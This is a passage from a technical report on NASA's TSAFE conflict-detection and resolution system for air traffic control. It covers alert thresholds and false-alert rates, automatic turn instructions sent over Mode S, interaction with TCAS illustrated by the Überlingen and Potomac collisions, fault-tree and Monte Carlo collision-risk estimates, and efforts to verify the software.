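If wake turbulence is not a concern, the program alerts when it predicts that *s* will fall below 0.75 within 40 seconds. With minimums of 3 miles and 1,000 feet, two aircraft at the same altitude reach that limit at 2.25 miles. A pair 1.5 miles and 500 feet apart has an *s* of about 0.71, which is also below the limit. Conflict Alert uses much smaller thresholds of 0.5 to 1.2 miles horizontally and 275 to 375 feet vertically, depending on the area.

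TSAFE does not issue an alert for two aircraft landing on parallel runways more than 4,300 feet apart unless their paths cross or one strays from its approach. Tang chose these limits partly based on how many alerts they produced. For aircraft following one another in wake turbulence, he set the limit at 70% of the required distance. Raising it to 85% would have increased the day's alerts from 9 to 37 around Dallas and from 13 to 37 in Southern California.

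The 2020 version also reduces typing by taking most altitudes from the published restrictions on each route, so controllers need to enter only the exceptions.

Tang measured TSAFE's performance on recordings from 12 simulation runs in which retired controllers had handled approaches to Los Angeles. Across 173 losses of separation, TSAFE gave an average of 45 seconds' warning, slightly more than the 40 seconds that experienced controllers considered adequate, but about 20 percent of the warnings came less than 10 seconds ahead. False alerts made up 7.7 percent of the total, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 11 percent.

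That percentage probably makes the program look better than it is. The researchers had deliberately created extra conflicts, and flaws in the simulator added more, so an unusually large share of the alerts were true. Tang also replayed a full day of real traffic from each of two regions. He excluded 35 alerts that the system would have avoided if it had received missing altitudes, flight-plan changes or similar details. That left 28 alerts for the main airports around Dallas and 31 for Los Angeles. By his case-by-case account, 8 of the Dallas alerts and 3 of the Los Angeles alerts were false, or about 19 percent overall.

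Even so, the result compares well with that of Conflict Alert, the operational system. On the same day around Dallas, Conflict Alert raised 39 alerts involving the main airports, and Tang classed 33 of them, or 85 percent, as false. In 12 of these, it had projected an aircraft straight across the approach path it was about to join, and in 14, through an altitude where it was due to level off. Tang dismissed 5 others because they did not meet TSAFE's own rules for an alert, which makes the comparison slightly circular. If those 5 were not counted as false, the share of false alerts would still be 72 percent.

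### What false alerts do to controllers

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar and alert data from 495 conflict alerts to test the common fear that controllers who see too many false alerts will stop responding to true ones (the "cry wolf" effect). They found no sign that higher false-alert rates made controllers ignore true alerts or respond to them more slowly. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared. This is reassuring about en route controllers who are already watching a conflict, but it is weaker evidence about controllers who have not noticed one, which is when a backup is needed.

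The FAA has also considered a simpler remedy, shortening the look-ahead time for Conflict Alert on terminal displays. Its *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation that tested this change with controllers. A shorter look-ahead should remove some false alerts but leaves less time to act on the true ones. TSAFE's designers tried to avoid that tradeoff by improving the prediction. NASA also tested the terminal version of TSAFE with controllers.

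### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, published that March, shows that Conflict Alert sounded in the control tower before the collision.

About two minutes before the impact, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The crew said they could see it and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed. Twenty seconds before the impact, the controller asked the crew whether they had the jet in sight, and the cockpit recordings picked up the conflict alert in the background of that call. Three seconds later the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but the helicopter's own microphone was briefly transmitting,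 and its crew may not have heard the words "pass behind the". The crew again said they had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved.

The jet's TCAS had also announced nearby traffic 19 seconds before impact, but TCAS does not tell pilots to climb or descend that close to the ground. In January 2026 the Board mainly blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route so close to an approach path, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to keep apart by sight.

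Conflict Alert detected the danger, and the controller spoke to the helicopter crew while the alert was sounding. The response failed. It relied on a partly blocked radio call and on a crew who believed they could see the right aircraft. Tang's recordings came from Texas and California more than ten years earlier, so they are not evidence of how TSAFE would have handled this encounter.

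## How TSAFE would issue its own instructions

An alert helps only if someone responds in time. In 2008, Erzberger and Heere worked out how TSAFE would calculate a turn to resolve a conflict, and when it could send that turn to an aircraft without the controller's approval. A synthesized voice in the cockpit would read the instruction to the pilots.

### Why turn radius matters

In the last two minutes, the turn can take up most of the time available, so TSAFE has to include it from the start, whereas the Autoresolver corrects for it afterwards.

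A jet turns by banking, which tilts its lift to one side. The radius of the turn is

*R = V² / (g tan φ)*

where *V* is the airspeed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. Erzberger and Heere chose 15 degrees to represent an airliner's standard turn and 30 degrees for a steep one. At 480 knots, a 15-degree bank gives a radius of about 12.5 nautical miles, and a 30-degree bank about 5.8. The radius grows with the square of the speed, so at 400 knots the figures fall to 8.7 and 4.0.

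A jet at 480 knots flies 8 miles in one minute. At a 15-degree bank, it turns about 37 degrees in that time and ends up 2.5 miles to the side of its old course. A program that treated the turn as instant would place it 4.8 miles to the side, and might approve a turn that left the jet too close to another aircraft. Even a 30-degree bank moves the jet only about 4.7 miles sideways in the first minute. TSAFE does not use speed changes because airliners respond to them too slowly.

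### Choosing the turn

TSAFE uses one simple kind of horizontal manoeuvre, a turn at a fixed bank angle followed by straight flight at constant speed. The path is a circular arc and then a straight line, so ordinary algebra gives the distance between the two aircraft at every moment. TSAFE therefore doesn't need the Autoresolver's trajectory engine, which helps keep the two programs independent. The instruction is also easy to speak and fly, since it contains only a direction, a heading change and, if the turn has to be steep, a request to expedite.

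TSAFE first considers turning one aircraft at a 15-degree bank. It has four options, since either aircraft can turn left or right, and gives priority to the one that preserves the required separation with the smallest heading change. If none works, it tries the same four at a 30-degree bank. If those fail too, it has both aircraft turn at a 30-degree bank for the same length of time. If no joint turn can prevent a loss of separation, TSAFE picks the one that keeps the aircraft farthest apart at their closest point. Both then keep turning, if possible, until they regain the required separation.

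To find how far an aircraft should turn, the program relies on the fact that once the gap between two aircraft has begun to widen, it will keep widening if the turning aircraft straightens out. If the aircraft straightens out earlier, the gap keeps shrinking for a while. The program first calculates how close the two would come if the turn simply continued. If that distance meets the separation standard, a smaller turn that only just meets it must also exist, and the program searches for it.

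The smallest turn can be a poor choice if it leaves the two paths nearly parallel, because the closest approach may then come many minutes later and a small heading error can change it greatly. Erzberger and Heere therefore have the program use the larger turn if the smaller one would delay the closest approach by more than 20 percent.

TSAFE also rejects any manoeuvre that would bring the turning aircraft within 6 miles of a third one during the next 3 minutes. It then tries turning the aircraft the opposite way, turning the other aircraft in the pair, banking more steeply, and turning both aircraft. If all of these fail, as they may in dense traffic, Erzberger and Heere suggest climbing or descending, turning further, or accepting the path that leaves the most room.

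### Two crossing jets

In the paper's main example, jet A flies north at 400 knots and jet B flies west at 480 knots, at the same altitude. B is 12 miles east and 12.5 miles north of A. If neither turns, B will cross just ahead of A and they will pass 1.9 miles apart. They are about 73 seconds from losing separation. At a 15-degree bank, the four options for a single aircraft are:

| Manoeuvre | Heading change | Closest distance |
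|---|---|---|
| B turns right | 22.5 degrees | 5.0 miles |
| A turns right | 35 degrees | 5.0 miles |
| A turns left | 102.5 degrees | 5.6 miles |
| B turns left | 62.5 degrees | 2.6 miles (fails) |

TSAFE chooses the first, which takes B farther ahead of A.

The left turn by A is risky because A would be trying to pass in front of a faster aircraft. A turn of about 20 degrees would cause a collision. The separation improves as the turn increases to 60 degrees, but a turn of about 80 degrees would also cause a collision, several minutes later. A slightly larger turn gives 5 miles of separation. The program excludes this unstable range because a pilot could not be expected to fly the heading precisely enough. If A turns right instead, it passes behind B, and the separation grows steadily with the size of the turn. Controllers also prefer to send one aircraft behind the other because the result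 is more predictable.

One minute later, with no action taken, the jets are 7 miles apart and about 13 seconds from losing separation. No turn within the bank limit can now prevent the loss. The best joint manoeuvre is for A to turn left and B to turn right, both at 30 degrees. The jets then come within 4.5 miles of each other after half a minute and regain 5 miles about 14 seconds later. If both turned right, the closest distance would be 4.2 miles. The other two combinations give 1.8 and 1.6 miles, slightly worse than leaving both jets on their original courses.

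After the one-minute delay, both jets must turn steeply, whereas a gentle manoeuvre by one would have been enough before, although 4.5 miles is still far from a collision. These results assume that the pilots begin turning immediately. If B began its 22.5-degree turn 20 seconds late, the closest distance would be about 4.4 miles instead of 5, according to the same equations. The algorithm adds a margin to the required distance because pilots vary in how steeply they bank, and a working system would also need to allow for delay.

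Erzberger and Heere also wanted TSAFE to use climbs and descents, which Paielli studied separately. In simulation, his vertical methods alone resolved 84 of the 100 recorded operational errors he tested. This is a good result, because operational errors tend to be harder to detect and resolve than routine conflicts. But his methods included rejecting a controller's new altitude if it could cause a conflict, so the figure covers more than TSAFE's instructions to pilots. In 2008 nobody had combined the vertical and horizontal methods in one system. Paielli and Bach still described TSAFE as a research prototype in 2013.

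### When TSAFE could act without the controller

When TSAFE detected a conflict less than two minutes before the loss of separation, the labels of the two aircraft would flash on the controller's display. The label of the aircraft to be turned would also show the direction and size of the proposed turn. Until one minute remained, the controller could block the instruction, send it, or wait. After that, TSAFE would send the instruction automatically, replacing the controller's most recent clearance.

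| Situation | What happens | Who is responsible for resolving the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The controller blocks the instruction | The controller resolves the conflict by the usual methods | Controller |
| The controller sends the instruction | TSAFE transmits it immediately | TSAFE |
| One minute remains and the controller has not chosen | TSAFE transmits it automatically | TSAFE |
| TSAFE first detects the conflict with less than one minute left | TSAFE transmits it immediately and informs the controller | TSAFE |

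In the example of the crossing jets, the controller would have 13 seconds to choose before TSAFE took over.

The controller would generally not be to blame if TSAFE detected a conflict late and its instruction failed to prevent a loss of separation. But the controller would be to blame for causing the loss with a clearance issued less than a minute beforehand, the kind of mistake TSAFE has least time to correct. In the case Paielli describes, the controller issued a descent clearance 39 seconds before the loss of separation. TSAFE would send an instruction as soon as it detected the conflict, but the controller would still be responsible for the error.

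If a controller blocked an instruction and then misjudged the conflict, TSAFE would not send the instruction as a backup, because the one-minute rule applies only when the controller has neither blocked nor sent it. The only automatic or independent protection left would be TCAS and the pilots' eyes. Erzberger and Heere may have accepted this risk because letting TSAFE override a block would result in competing instructions to the same aircraft, which the option to block is meant to prevent.

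The rule also lets controllers deliberately leave a conflict to TSAFE without penalty. Erzberger and Heere wanted this because it would reduce workload and let each controller handle more aircraft. But controllers who routinely waited for TSAFE would miss the minute in which a gentle turn by one aircraft is enough to resolve the conflict, and TSAFE would become a routine part of traffic control rather than a backup.

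Once the aircraft were safely apart, TSAFE would hand control back to the controller through a message on the display, and the controller would return the diverted aircraft to its flight plan. In the full Advanced Airspace Concept, the Autoresolver would do this instead. The pilots and the controller would need to know exactly when the handover happened, but the paper leaves the procedure for this undefined. It also calls for real-time simulations to test whether controllers would accept the arrangement. In *Human/automation response strategies in tactical conflict situations* (2009), Homola, Mercer and colleagues had controllers handle tactical conflicts with and without TSAFE's help.

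### Sending the instruction by Mode S

Voice radio would be too slow and too easily blocked for an instruction this urgent. Erzberger and Heere proposed sending it over Mode S, which lets ground radar exchange short digital messages with an individual aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers radar signals. Airliners already carried Mode S because TCAS uses it, so they would need only minor changes to receive TSAFE's instructions.

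A standard message has 112 bits, of which 56 are free for content. A turn instruction needs fewer than 56, so the spare bits could identify the other aircraft and give its position. The transponder checks each message for errors and acknowledges it if it finds none. If no acknowledgement arrives, the ground system sends the message again. The ground system can also ask the transponder to return a copy of the instruction, then compare the copy with the original. This confirms that the aircraft's equipment has received the right instruction, but not that the pilot has heard it or will follow it.

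The main delay comes from the radar antenna, which can exchange messages with an aircraft only while pointing at it, once every 12 seconds en route and every 4.6 seconds near an airport. An instruction could therefore wait up to 12 seconds before being sent. Erzberger and Heere considered this acceptable. It probably is when a full minute remains, but the two jets in the example close by about 2 miles in 12 seconds. If TSAFE detects a conflict only 13 seconds before the loss of separation, the wait could take up nearly all the remaining time.

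The FAA already used the link to send traffic information to some aircraft, but its en route computers would have needed new software for TSAFE. Erzberger and Heere were also willing to use the FAA's planned Data Comm link if it proved fast and reliable enough.

### The collision at Überlingen

TSAFE would add another source of urgent instructions to a cockpit that already had TCAS. Conflicting instructions from the ground and from TCAS had contributed to a collision over southern Germany.

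On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet bound for Brussels were both at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on courses almost at right angles. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two screens and noticed the conflict late. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger could not get through. The times below come from the FAA's account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

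| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on TCAS instructions |
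| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

Either instruction would probably have worked on its own. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded that the controller's instruction would have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The FAA concluded that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. TCAS had coordinated opposite manoeuvres for the two aircraft, but it could not take the controller's instruction into account.

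The controller was also unaware of TCAS's instructions, which appeared only in the cockpits. The Boeing's descent did not show on the radar display until 20 seconds before the collision, and another radio call overlapped the crew's report. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) concludes that by then the controller probably could not have found a safe new instruction.

The investigators also blamed contradictory rules. The Tupolev's operating manual gave priority to air traffic control, whereas the Boeing's crew had trained to follow TCAS. The same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan in January 2001, when a controller mixed up two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. The 747's crew followed the controller instead of a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other aircraft descended on TCAS instructions. The 747's last-second dive avoided a collision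 but seriously injured nine people.

From November 2003, international rules placed more weight on following TCAS and prohibited pilots from manoeuvring in the opposite direction to its instructions. A revision of TCAS published in 2008 made it better able to reverse its instructions when one crew manoeuvres against them. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance that a crew who ignore a TCAS instruction effectively take responsibility for safe separation. These changes establish which instruction a crew should obey, but the crew must still recognise where an instruction came from within seconds.

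### Keeping TSAFE and TCAS from interfering

TSAFE's first protection is its head start over TCAS. For two jets on a collision course at right angles, at the speeds in Erzberger and Heere's example, TSAFE would act about 54 seconds before TCAS if it acted at the one-minute limit. That is usually enough time for the turn to remove the danger before TCAS reacts. If TSAFE detected the conflict only 10 seconds before the loss of separation, its head start would shrink to 4 seconds, and the data link delay could make the TCAS instruction arrive first.

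An automatic ground system might therefore have prevented the contradictory instructions at Überlingen. Based on their closing speed, the aircraft would have reached TSAFE's one-minute limit about 85 seconds before the collision, nearly 50 seconds before TCAS told the crews to climb and descend. But maintenance had disabled part of the ground system that night, and TSAFE would have helped only if it had kept running.

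Erzberger and Heere suggested limiting TSAFE to horizontal turns when both systems act. TCAS commands only climbs and descents, so a turn would not directly contradict it. In principle, a pilot could turn left for TSAFE and climb for TCAS at the same time. This is the strongest part of their answer, since it would remove the contradiction that caused the Überlingen collision.

This restriction is only a partial answer. It would give up the vertical manoeuvres that worked well in Paielli's tests and that the paper proposes including. Two synthesized voices could still confuse a crew who had to react within seconds. The paper recommends training in the difference between the systems but does not say whether a pilot should finish TSAFE's turn after TCAS commands a climb. Turning also makes it harder to climb, because a jet in a level 30-degree bank needs about 15 percent more lift than in straight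 flight, which adds drag and leaves less power for climbing.

Mode S could also help, because ground stations can query an aircraft's transponder to find out whether TCAS is active and what instructions it has given. TSAFE could use the reply to avoid sending an incompatible instruction. The Zurich controller didn't have this information, and after the Überlingen collision the BFU recommended sending TCAS instructions to the ground. However, with a 12-second radar cycle, TSAFE's information could be out of date. At Überlingen, the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, which is enough time for about three readings.

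Later research left largely open the hardest part of the problem, which is how TSAFE can work safely alongside TCAS. Paielli treated safe interaction with TCAS as a requirement but did not study it in his work on vertical manoeuvres. Erzberger and Heere cite a 2008 study, led by Huabin Tang, of how the two systems might interfere and how to prevent it. Thipphavong later simulated failures of TSAFE and TCAS together and found that they share two parts, the Mode S transponder and the cockpit speaker. A failed transponder could both block TSAFE's message and disable TCAS. When he made transponder failures 100 times more likely, his estimate of the average time between collisions fell from 246 years to 10.

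That simulation assumes that pilots correctly carry out every conflict-free instruction they receive and that the conflict then ends. It can show what happens when neither system issues an instruction, but not what a crew would do if both issued one at the same time.

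## Estimating collision risk and proving the software

Thipphavong's estimate of 246 years between collisions would take centuries to check by observation, so researchers estimated the risk from the failure rates of the system's parts. This works fairly well for hardware, because engineers can measure how often a radio breaks down. Software doesn't wear out, but it fails when it meets a situation that its programmers handled wrongly or never considered, so researchers also looked for ways to prove that TSAFE's code was correct.

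### How a fault tree gives a collision rate

A fault tree starts from the event to avoid, here a collision, and works back to the failures that could cause it. Any one of several failures can stop a single layer. TSAFE cannot help if its computer fails or its message never reaches the aircraft, and when these failures are rare, the analyst adds their probabilities. A collision requires every layer to fail. If the layers fail independently, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, then multiplies the result by the number of dangerous encounters in a year to get the expected number of collisions per year.

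As an invented example, suppose 100,000 encounters a year would end in a collision if nothing intervened. The main program fails in 1 encounter out of 1,000, the backup also fails in 1 out of 1,000, and the collision avoidance system on board fails in 1 out of 10:

*100,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01 collisions a year*

That is one collision a century. Now suppose that both ground programs get their data from the same feed, which is down during 1 encounter out of 100,000. This adds

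*100,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.1 collisions a year*

and the system now has a collision about every 9 years. The feed fails a hundred times less often than either program, yet it causes ten of every eleven collisions. Making both programs ten times more reliable would only stretch the interval to about 10 years. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### The fault-tree studies of 2004 and 2006

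J. W. Andrews of MIT Lincoln Laboratory made the first fault-tree analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept in 2004. Erzberger's paper of that year summarises it. The analysis covers a mature system, in which aircraft follow 4D trajectories sent by data link. It sorts the faults that could lead to a loss of separation into four classes.

| Class of fault | For example |
|---|---|
| Faults under nominal conditions | All the equipment works, but ordinary prediction errors bring two aircraft too close |
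| Incorrect information | An aircraft receives a wrong trajectory and flies it |
| Inability to follow instructions | An aircraft loses an engine and cannot hold its altitude |
| Interruption of ground service | The ground computers stop |

Andrews took his parameters from historical data where he could and otherwise from assumptions about future air traffic. His preliminary result was that the expected time between collisions would be significantly longer than under the current system, though Erzberger does not say how much longer. Erzberger credits much of the gain to secure transmission of trajectories, prompt solutions to conflicts, and the minutes of clear flight built into each path.

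Andrews, Erzberger and Welch (2006) extended the work in *Safety analysis for advanced separation concepts*. According to Thipphavong, their results suggest that the concept could reach the level of safety that people would expect in 20 to 30 years' time, if designers included suitable safety features. By 2010 Erzberger and colleagues were citing the analysis as evidence that collision risk would be acceptably low at up to three times current traffic.

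If traffic tripled, there would be nine times as many encounters under the usual rule that encounters grow with the square of traffic. The safety layers would then have to fail a ninth as often to keep the yearly number of collisions the same. Whether the risk is "acceptably low" depends on the target someone chooses, and a fault tree built partly on assumptions about the future can only estimate the risk if those assumptions hold.

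### Coasting through an outage

The fourth class of fault is a ground system that stops. The 2004 analysis found that traffic could "coast" through such an interruption with low collision risk.

This is possible because each stored trajectory is already clear for some minutes ahead, typically 10, and includes the return to the flight plan, so the aircraft needs no further message during that time. With a human controller, a radio failure can leave an aircraft on a heading that was meant to be temporary.

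The protection runs out quickly in dense traffic. At the highest traffic level in the 2006 Cleveland simulation, a new conflict appeared about every 14 seconds on average. At that rate, a ten-minute outage would leave a backlog of about 40 conflicts just as the clear paths were expiring. Coasting also relies on aircraft flying as predicted, and it does not help if the computers keep running but send bad trajectories.

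### Ten billion simulated encounters

A fault tree becomes unmanageable when analysts break each layer into its components, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. David Blum and colleagues, including Thipphavong, therefore used Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates the same kind of encounter many times, choosing the failures at random each time, and counts how many end badly.

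Each trial begins eight minutes before two aircraft would pass within a few hundred feet of each other. Every 30 seconds, the ground programs try again to detect the conflict and send a solution. If they never succeed, avoiding a collision depends on TCAS and the pilots' eyes. Out of ten billion trials, 262 ended in a near mid-air collision and 89 in a collision.

That run took almost 16 hours, too long to repeat for every input the researchers wanted to vary. Thipphavong cut the time to about an hour by simulating in stages. He first collected cases in which one function failed, then used only those cases as starting points for simulating the next function. He estimated 246 years between collisions, compared with 281 years from the full simulation. Chance could easily produce that difference with so few collisions.

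The staged method also shows which combinations of failures lead to near mid-air collisions. In every row of the table, TCAS and the pilots have failed as well.

| What went wrong on the ground | Near mid-air collisions per billion encounters |
|---|---|
| The system could not locate at least one aircraft | 27 |
| Neither program detected the conflict | 1.7 |
| Only TSAFE detected it, but could not find or send a solution | 0.0085 |
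| Only the Autoresolver detected it, but could not find or send a solution | 0.0066 |
| Both detected it, but neither could find or send a solution | 0.00004 |

About 94 percent of the risk comes from the first row, where having two programs makes no difference. The main cause is the Mode S transponder. It serves TSAFE and TCAS, and in the model it also answers the ground radar and broadcasts the aircraft's satellite position, so if it fails, all three automatic layers fail. The Monte Carlo work thus shifted concern from the two programs to the equipment they share.

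Volovoi (2011), in *A Conceptual and Computational Framework for Identifying and Predicting the Performance*, reached a similar conclusion using equations instead of random trials. He calculated that all three automatic layers had about a 1.5 in ten million chance of failing in an encounter. Transponder failures accounted for 1.1 of that 1.5.

### How much the inputs decide

The very small numbers at the bottom of the table deserve less trust than those at the top. Thipphavong assigns a failure probability of one in a million to the part of each program that finds solutions. The figure for the Autoresolver comes from the 2006 fault-tree study, and the one for TSAFE is an assumption. The Autoresolver has a million lines of code, and Erzberger thought nobody could establish its reliability, yet it gets the same failure probability as TSAFE, the small backup meant to compensate for that uncertainty.

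That rate is also hard to reconcile with the traffic simulations. Aweiss and colleagues' tests left 4 to 6 percent of conflicts unresolved when aircraft flew slightly imperfectly. A later attempt or TSAFE would presumably resolve many of those. But if each program finally failed to find a solution in just one conflict out of a thousand, independently of the other, then using the study's figures for TCAS and pilots, this would add about 57 near mid-air collisions per billion encounters, twice the total in the table.

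Thipphavong varied several other inputs one at a time.

| Change | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 246 years |
| Transponders fail 10 times as often | 157 years |
| Half of near mid-air collisions become collisions, instead of 28 percent | 143 years |
| Pilots fail to see and avoid the other aircraft in 50 percent of cases, instead of 30 percent | 141 years |
| Both programs fail to detect conflicts 20 percent more often | 101 years |

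The figure for pilots looks optimistic. In *A Review of Function Allocation and En Route Separation Assurance*, Lewis, Aweiss and colleagues (2016) point out that crews cannot reliably see other aircraft early enough in cloud and at jet speeds. If pilots never saw the other aircraft in time, the interval would fall to about 74 years.

The transponder figure is also doubtful. Volovoi traced it to a source that gives a rate ten times higher, and for 20 minutes of flight instead of two hours. Someone had apparently reduced it to allow for a spare transponder. The two models also disagree about how much a tenfold increase would matter. Volovoi's results imply that it would multiply the risk by about 7.5 and cut the interval to about 33 years, while Thipphavong's estimate is 157 years.

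Other assumptions make the system look worse than it might be. The simulation ignores the plain radar echo from an aircraft whose transponder has failed, which a controller could still use. It also counts TCAS as useless unless it works on both aircraft, although one crew's manoeuvre could be enough. Nobody can say whether these errors cancel out. The estimate of 246 years is more useful for finding the parts that matter most than as a forecast.

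### Where failures are not independent

Missed detections have a surprisingly large effect because of a less obvious assumption of independence. According to the curve Volovoi fitted to the study's data, a single check has about a 40 percent chance of detecting a conflict eight minutes ahead, 81 percent at three minutes and 96 percent at one. The system checks about 15 times during the countdown. If the checks are independent, multiplying the chances of a miss gives a probability below one in ten million that the system misses the conflict every time.

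If the chance of a miss rises by 20 percent on each of 15 checks, the chance of missing on all of them becomes about 15 times higher (1.2^15). This increase largely explains the drop from 246 years to 101.

The multiplication is valid only if each check is independent of the others. If the database holds the wrong altitude for an aircraft eight minutes before a conflict, it will probably still hold the wrong altitude 30 seconds later. Volovoi warns that errors persisting over time would make detection less likely. Repeated checks help against random noise in the radar data but do little against wrong information about where an aircraft is going.

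Both programs can make the same mistake because they read the same flight plans and assigned altitudes. Even TSAFE's straight-line path normally ends at the assigned altitude, so a wrongly entered altitude can keep both programs from detecting a conflict until shortly before the aircraft is due to level off.

Multiplying separate failure rates can produce implausibly small risks, as the data link shows. In the simulated system, the Autoresolver can reach either aircraft by data link or by voice. Volovoi calculates from the study's inputs that all four routes would fail on about 6 flights in a thousand trillion. But a power cut at one radio site might disable several routes together, and multiplying their separate failure rates doesn't account for that. The separate data links that Erzberger and colleagues wanted would reduce this risk only if they also had separate power, antennas and ground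 equipment.

Separate programs can also fail on the same inputs. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. Different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs were hard to handle correctly. The Autoresolver and TSAFE should fail together less often, since they solve different problems by different methods. But an encounter with a late descent or an unexpected turn is hard for both, and a realistic risk model would have to include these shared failures.

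The models also leave out harmful actions, such as false alarms and wrongly executed solutions, which Volovoi lists as separate kinds of failure that still need modelling. He adds that the models assume every component is working at the start of each encounter, so they omit the risk while the system recovers from an earlier breakdown. *Methodology for Collision Risk Assessment of Aircraft with Diverse Collision Avoidance Capabilities* describes a later approach that includes pilot delays and encounter geometry, with the Advanced Airspace Concept as one of its test cases.

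### Attempts to prove TSAFE correct

Erzberger wanted TSAFE to be small enough to prove correct mathematically, because a proof can cover every case that fits its assumptions, while tests cover only the cases someone tries. For his 2003 thesis, Dennis, a student of the MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson, built a prototype that followed aircraft on radar, projected their paths and flagged any aircraft that had left its route.

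Other researchers then used the prototype to try out verification methods. In 2005 Aysu Betin-Can, Tevfik Bultan and colleagues rewrote the parts that coordinate simultaneous tasks, planted errors in the new version, and searched for them by model checking. Model checking systematically explores the states a program can reach to find any that break a stated rule. It was effective at finding coordination errors. Such errors are dangerous because two tasks that update a flight's record at the same moment could leave it half old and half new, and ordinary tests may never reproduce that timing. But the method does not check whether a 22.5-degree turn is large enough to keep two jets apart.

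NASA researchers also studied TSAFE statistically, varying its parameters in a planned sequence of runs to map the boundaries where its behaviour changed. This method gives weaker assurance than a proof, but researchers can run it on the full program with recorded traffic.

Erzberger's premise that nobody could verify a million lines of code was reasonable in 2004. The machine-checked proof of the seL4 operating system kernel in 2009, the best-known later success, covered about 9,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, TSAFE's estimated 20,000 lines would take about 44 person-years and the Autoresolver's million more than 2,000. As of late 2026, AI systems can write many such proofs with less human labour, so the Autoresolver's size is a weaker reason for leaving it unproved than it was in 2004.

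Even when proofs take less work, people still have to decide what to prove. Harkleroad, Vela and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-based Modeling to Support NextGen Concept Assessment and Validation*, distinguish verification, which checks that something meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that it fits the real world. They cite evidence from space systems that more safety-related software errors come from the requirements than from the coding.

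Engineers might prove that whenever TSAFE chooses a turn for one aircraft, the turn keeps the pair 5 miles apart, provided the pilot begins immediately. But in Erzberger and Heere's example of two crossing jets, a pilot who starts the turn 20 seconds late passes the other jet at about 4.4 miles. The aircraft would lose separation even though the proof was correct and the program had no bug. Someone has to measure how late real pilots turn and include that delay in the requirement.

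### Two unusual flight plans

Real systems have failed on inputs their designers did not expect. On 30 April 2014, one flight plan disrupted the FAA's computers at Los Angeles Center. They were running En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), the system in which Erzberger had expected to install the Autoresolver and TSAFE.

The flight plan was for a U-2, a reconnaissance aircraft that flies far above airliners. The FAA explained that the software had misidentified the flight as a low-altitude one and begun working out a route below 10,000 feet. Processing the many possible routes through the low traffic used so much memory that it interrupted the processing of other flights. The FAA fixed the problem within an hour, then added memory and required every flight plan to include a specific altitude.

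The British failure on 28 August 2023 disabled a backup as well. An airliner's flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris contained two waypoints with the same name, about 4,000 nautical miles apart. According to the preliminary report by NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, the software confused them while looking for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It could not process the route, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong information. The backup then processed the same flight plan and shut down too, all within 20 seconds. Controllers could still see and talk to aircraft, but NATS had to process flight plans by hand and cut traffic sharply. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

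The system had handled over 15 million flight plans before this one. Once the main computer failed, its backup was practically certain to fail too, so a fault tree that multiplied their failure rates would have wrongly shown a tiny risk of losing both.

A proof that the code met its specification might not have helped either, because the designers intended the system to shut down when the data made no sense. The specification lacked a requirement that one bad flight plan must never stop the processing of all the others. If someone had written that requirement down, trying to prove that the code met it could well have exposed the fault.

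TSAFE would be better protected than the British backup because it would share no software with the Autoresolver. But it would still read the same flight plans, and two different programs can both fail on the same strange input. It would be sensible to require TSAFE to discard any plan it cannot interpret and protect that aircraft using the radar track alone.

### What a regulator would need to see

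Aviation authorities commonly require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner happen less than once in a billion flight hours. One copy of a system would have to run for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so regulators have to rely largely on analysis. Erzberger expected them to use fault trees like Andrews's when certifying the system.

Harkleroad and colleagues, writing for the FAA, are more cautious. They argue that engineers cannot just enlarge fault trees designed for fairly self-contained equipment to cover a network of ground computers, data links, cockpit systems and people. For a concept still in development, they say, a risk model may be able to show only whether a change would raise or lower the risk. This also applies to the studies of the Advanced Airspace Concept. They are useful for comparing designs, but a regulator could not treat 246 years as a measured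 property of an unfinished system.

In *An Aircraft Separation Algorithm with Feedback and Perturbation*, White of NASA's Langley Research Center treats it as an open question whether anyone can realistically show that a separation algorithm meets the FAA's safety requirements. He shows that it is possible in a local setting with turbulence and imperfect flying. His method could handle a problem a thousand to ten thousand times more complex, but he judges that this is still not enough to include every detail of the whole airspace. Researchers would first have to establish which details they could safely leave out.

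Certification also needs a settled description of what the system should do. According to Lewis and colleagues, the FAA's Inspector General found in 2014 that the agency had still not defined the level of automation for keeping aircraft apart, or how to divide responsibility between the ground and the cockpit.

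## Experiments with controllers working alongside the automation

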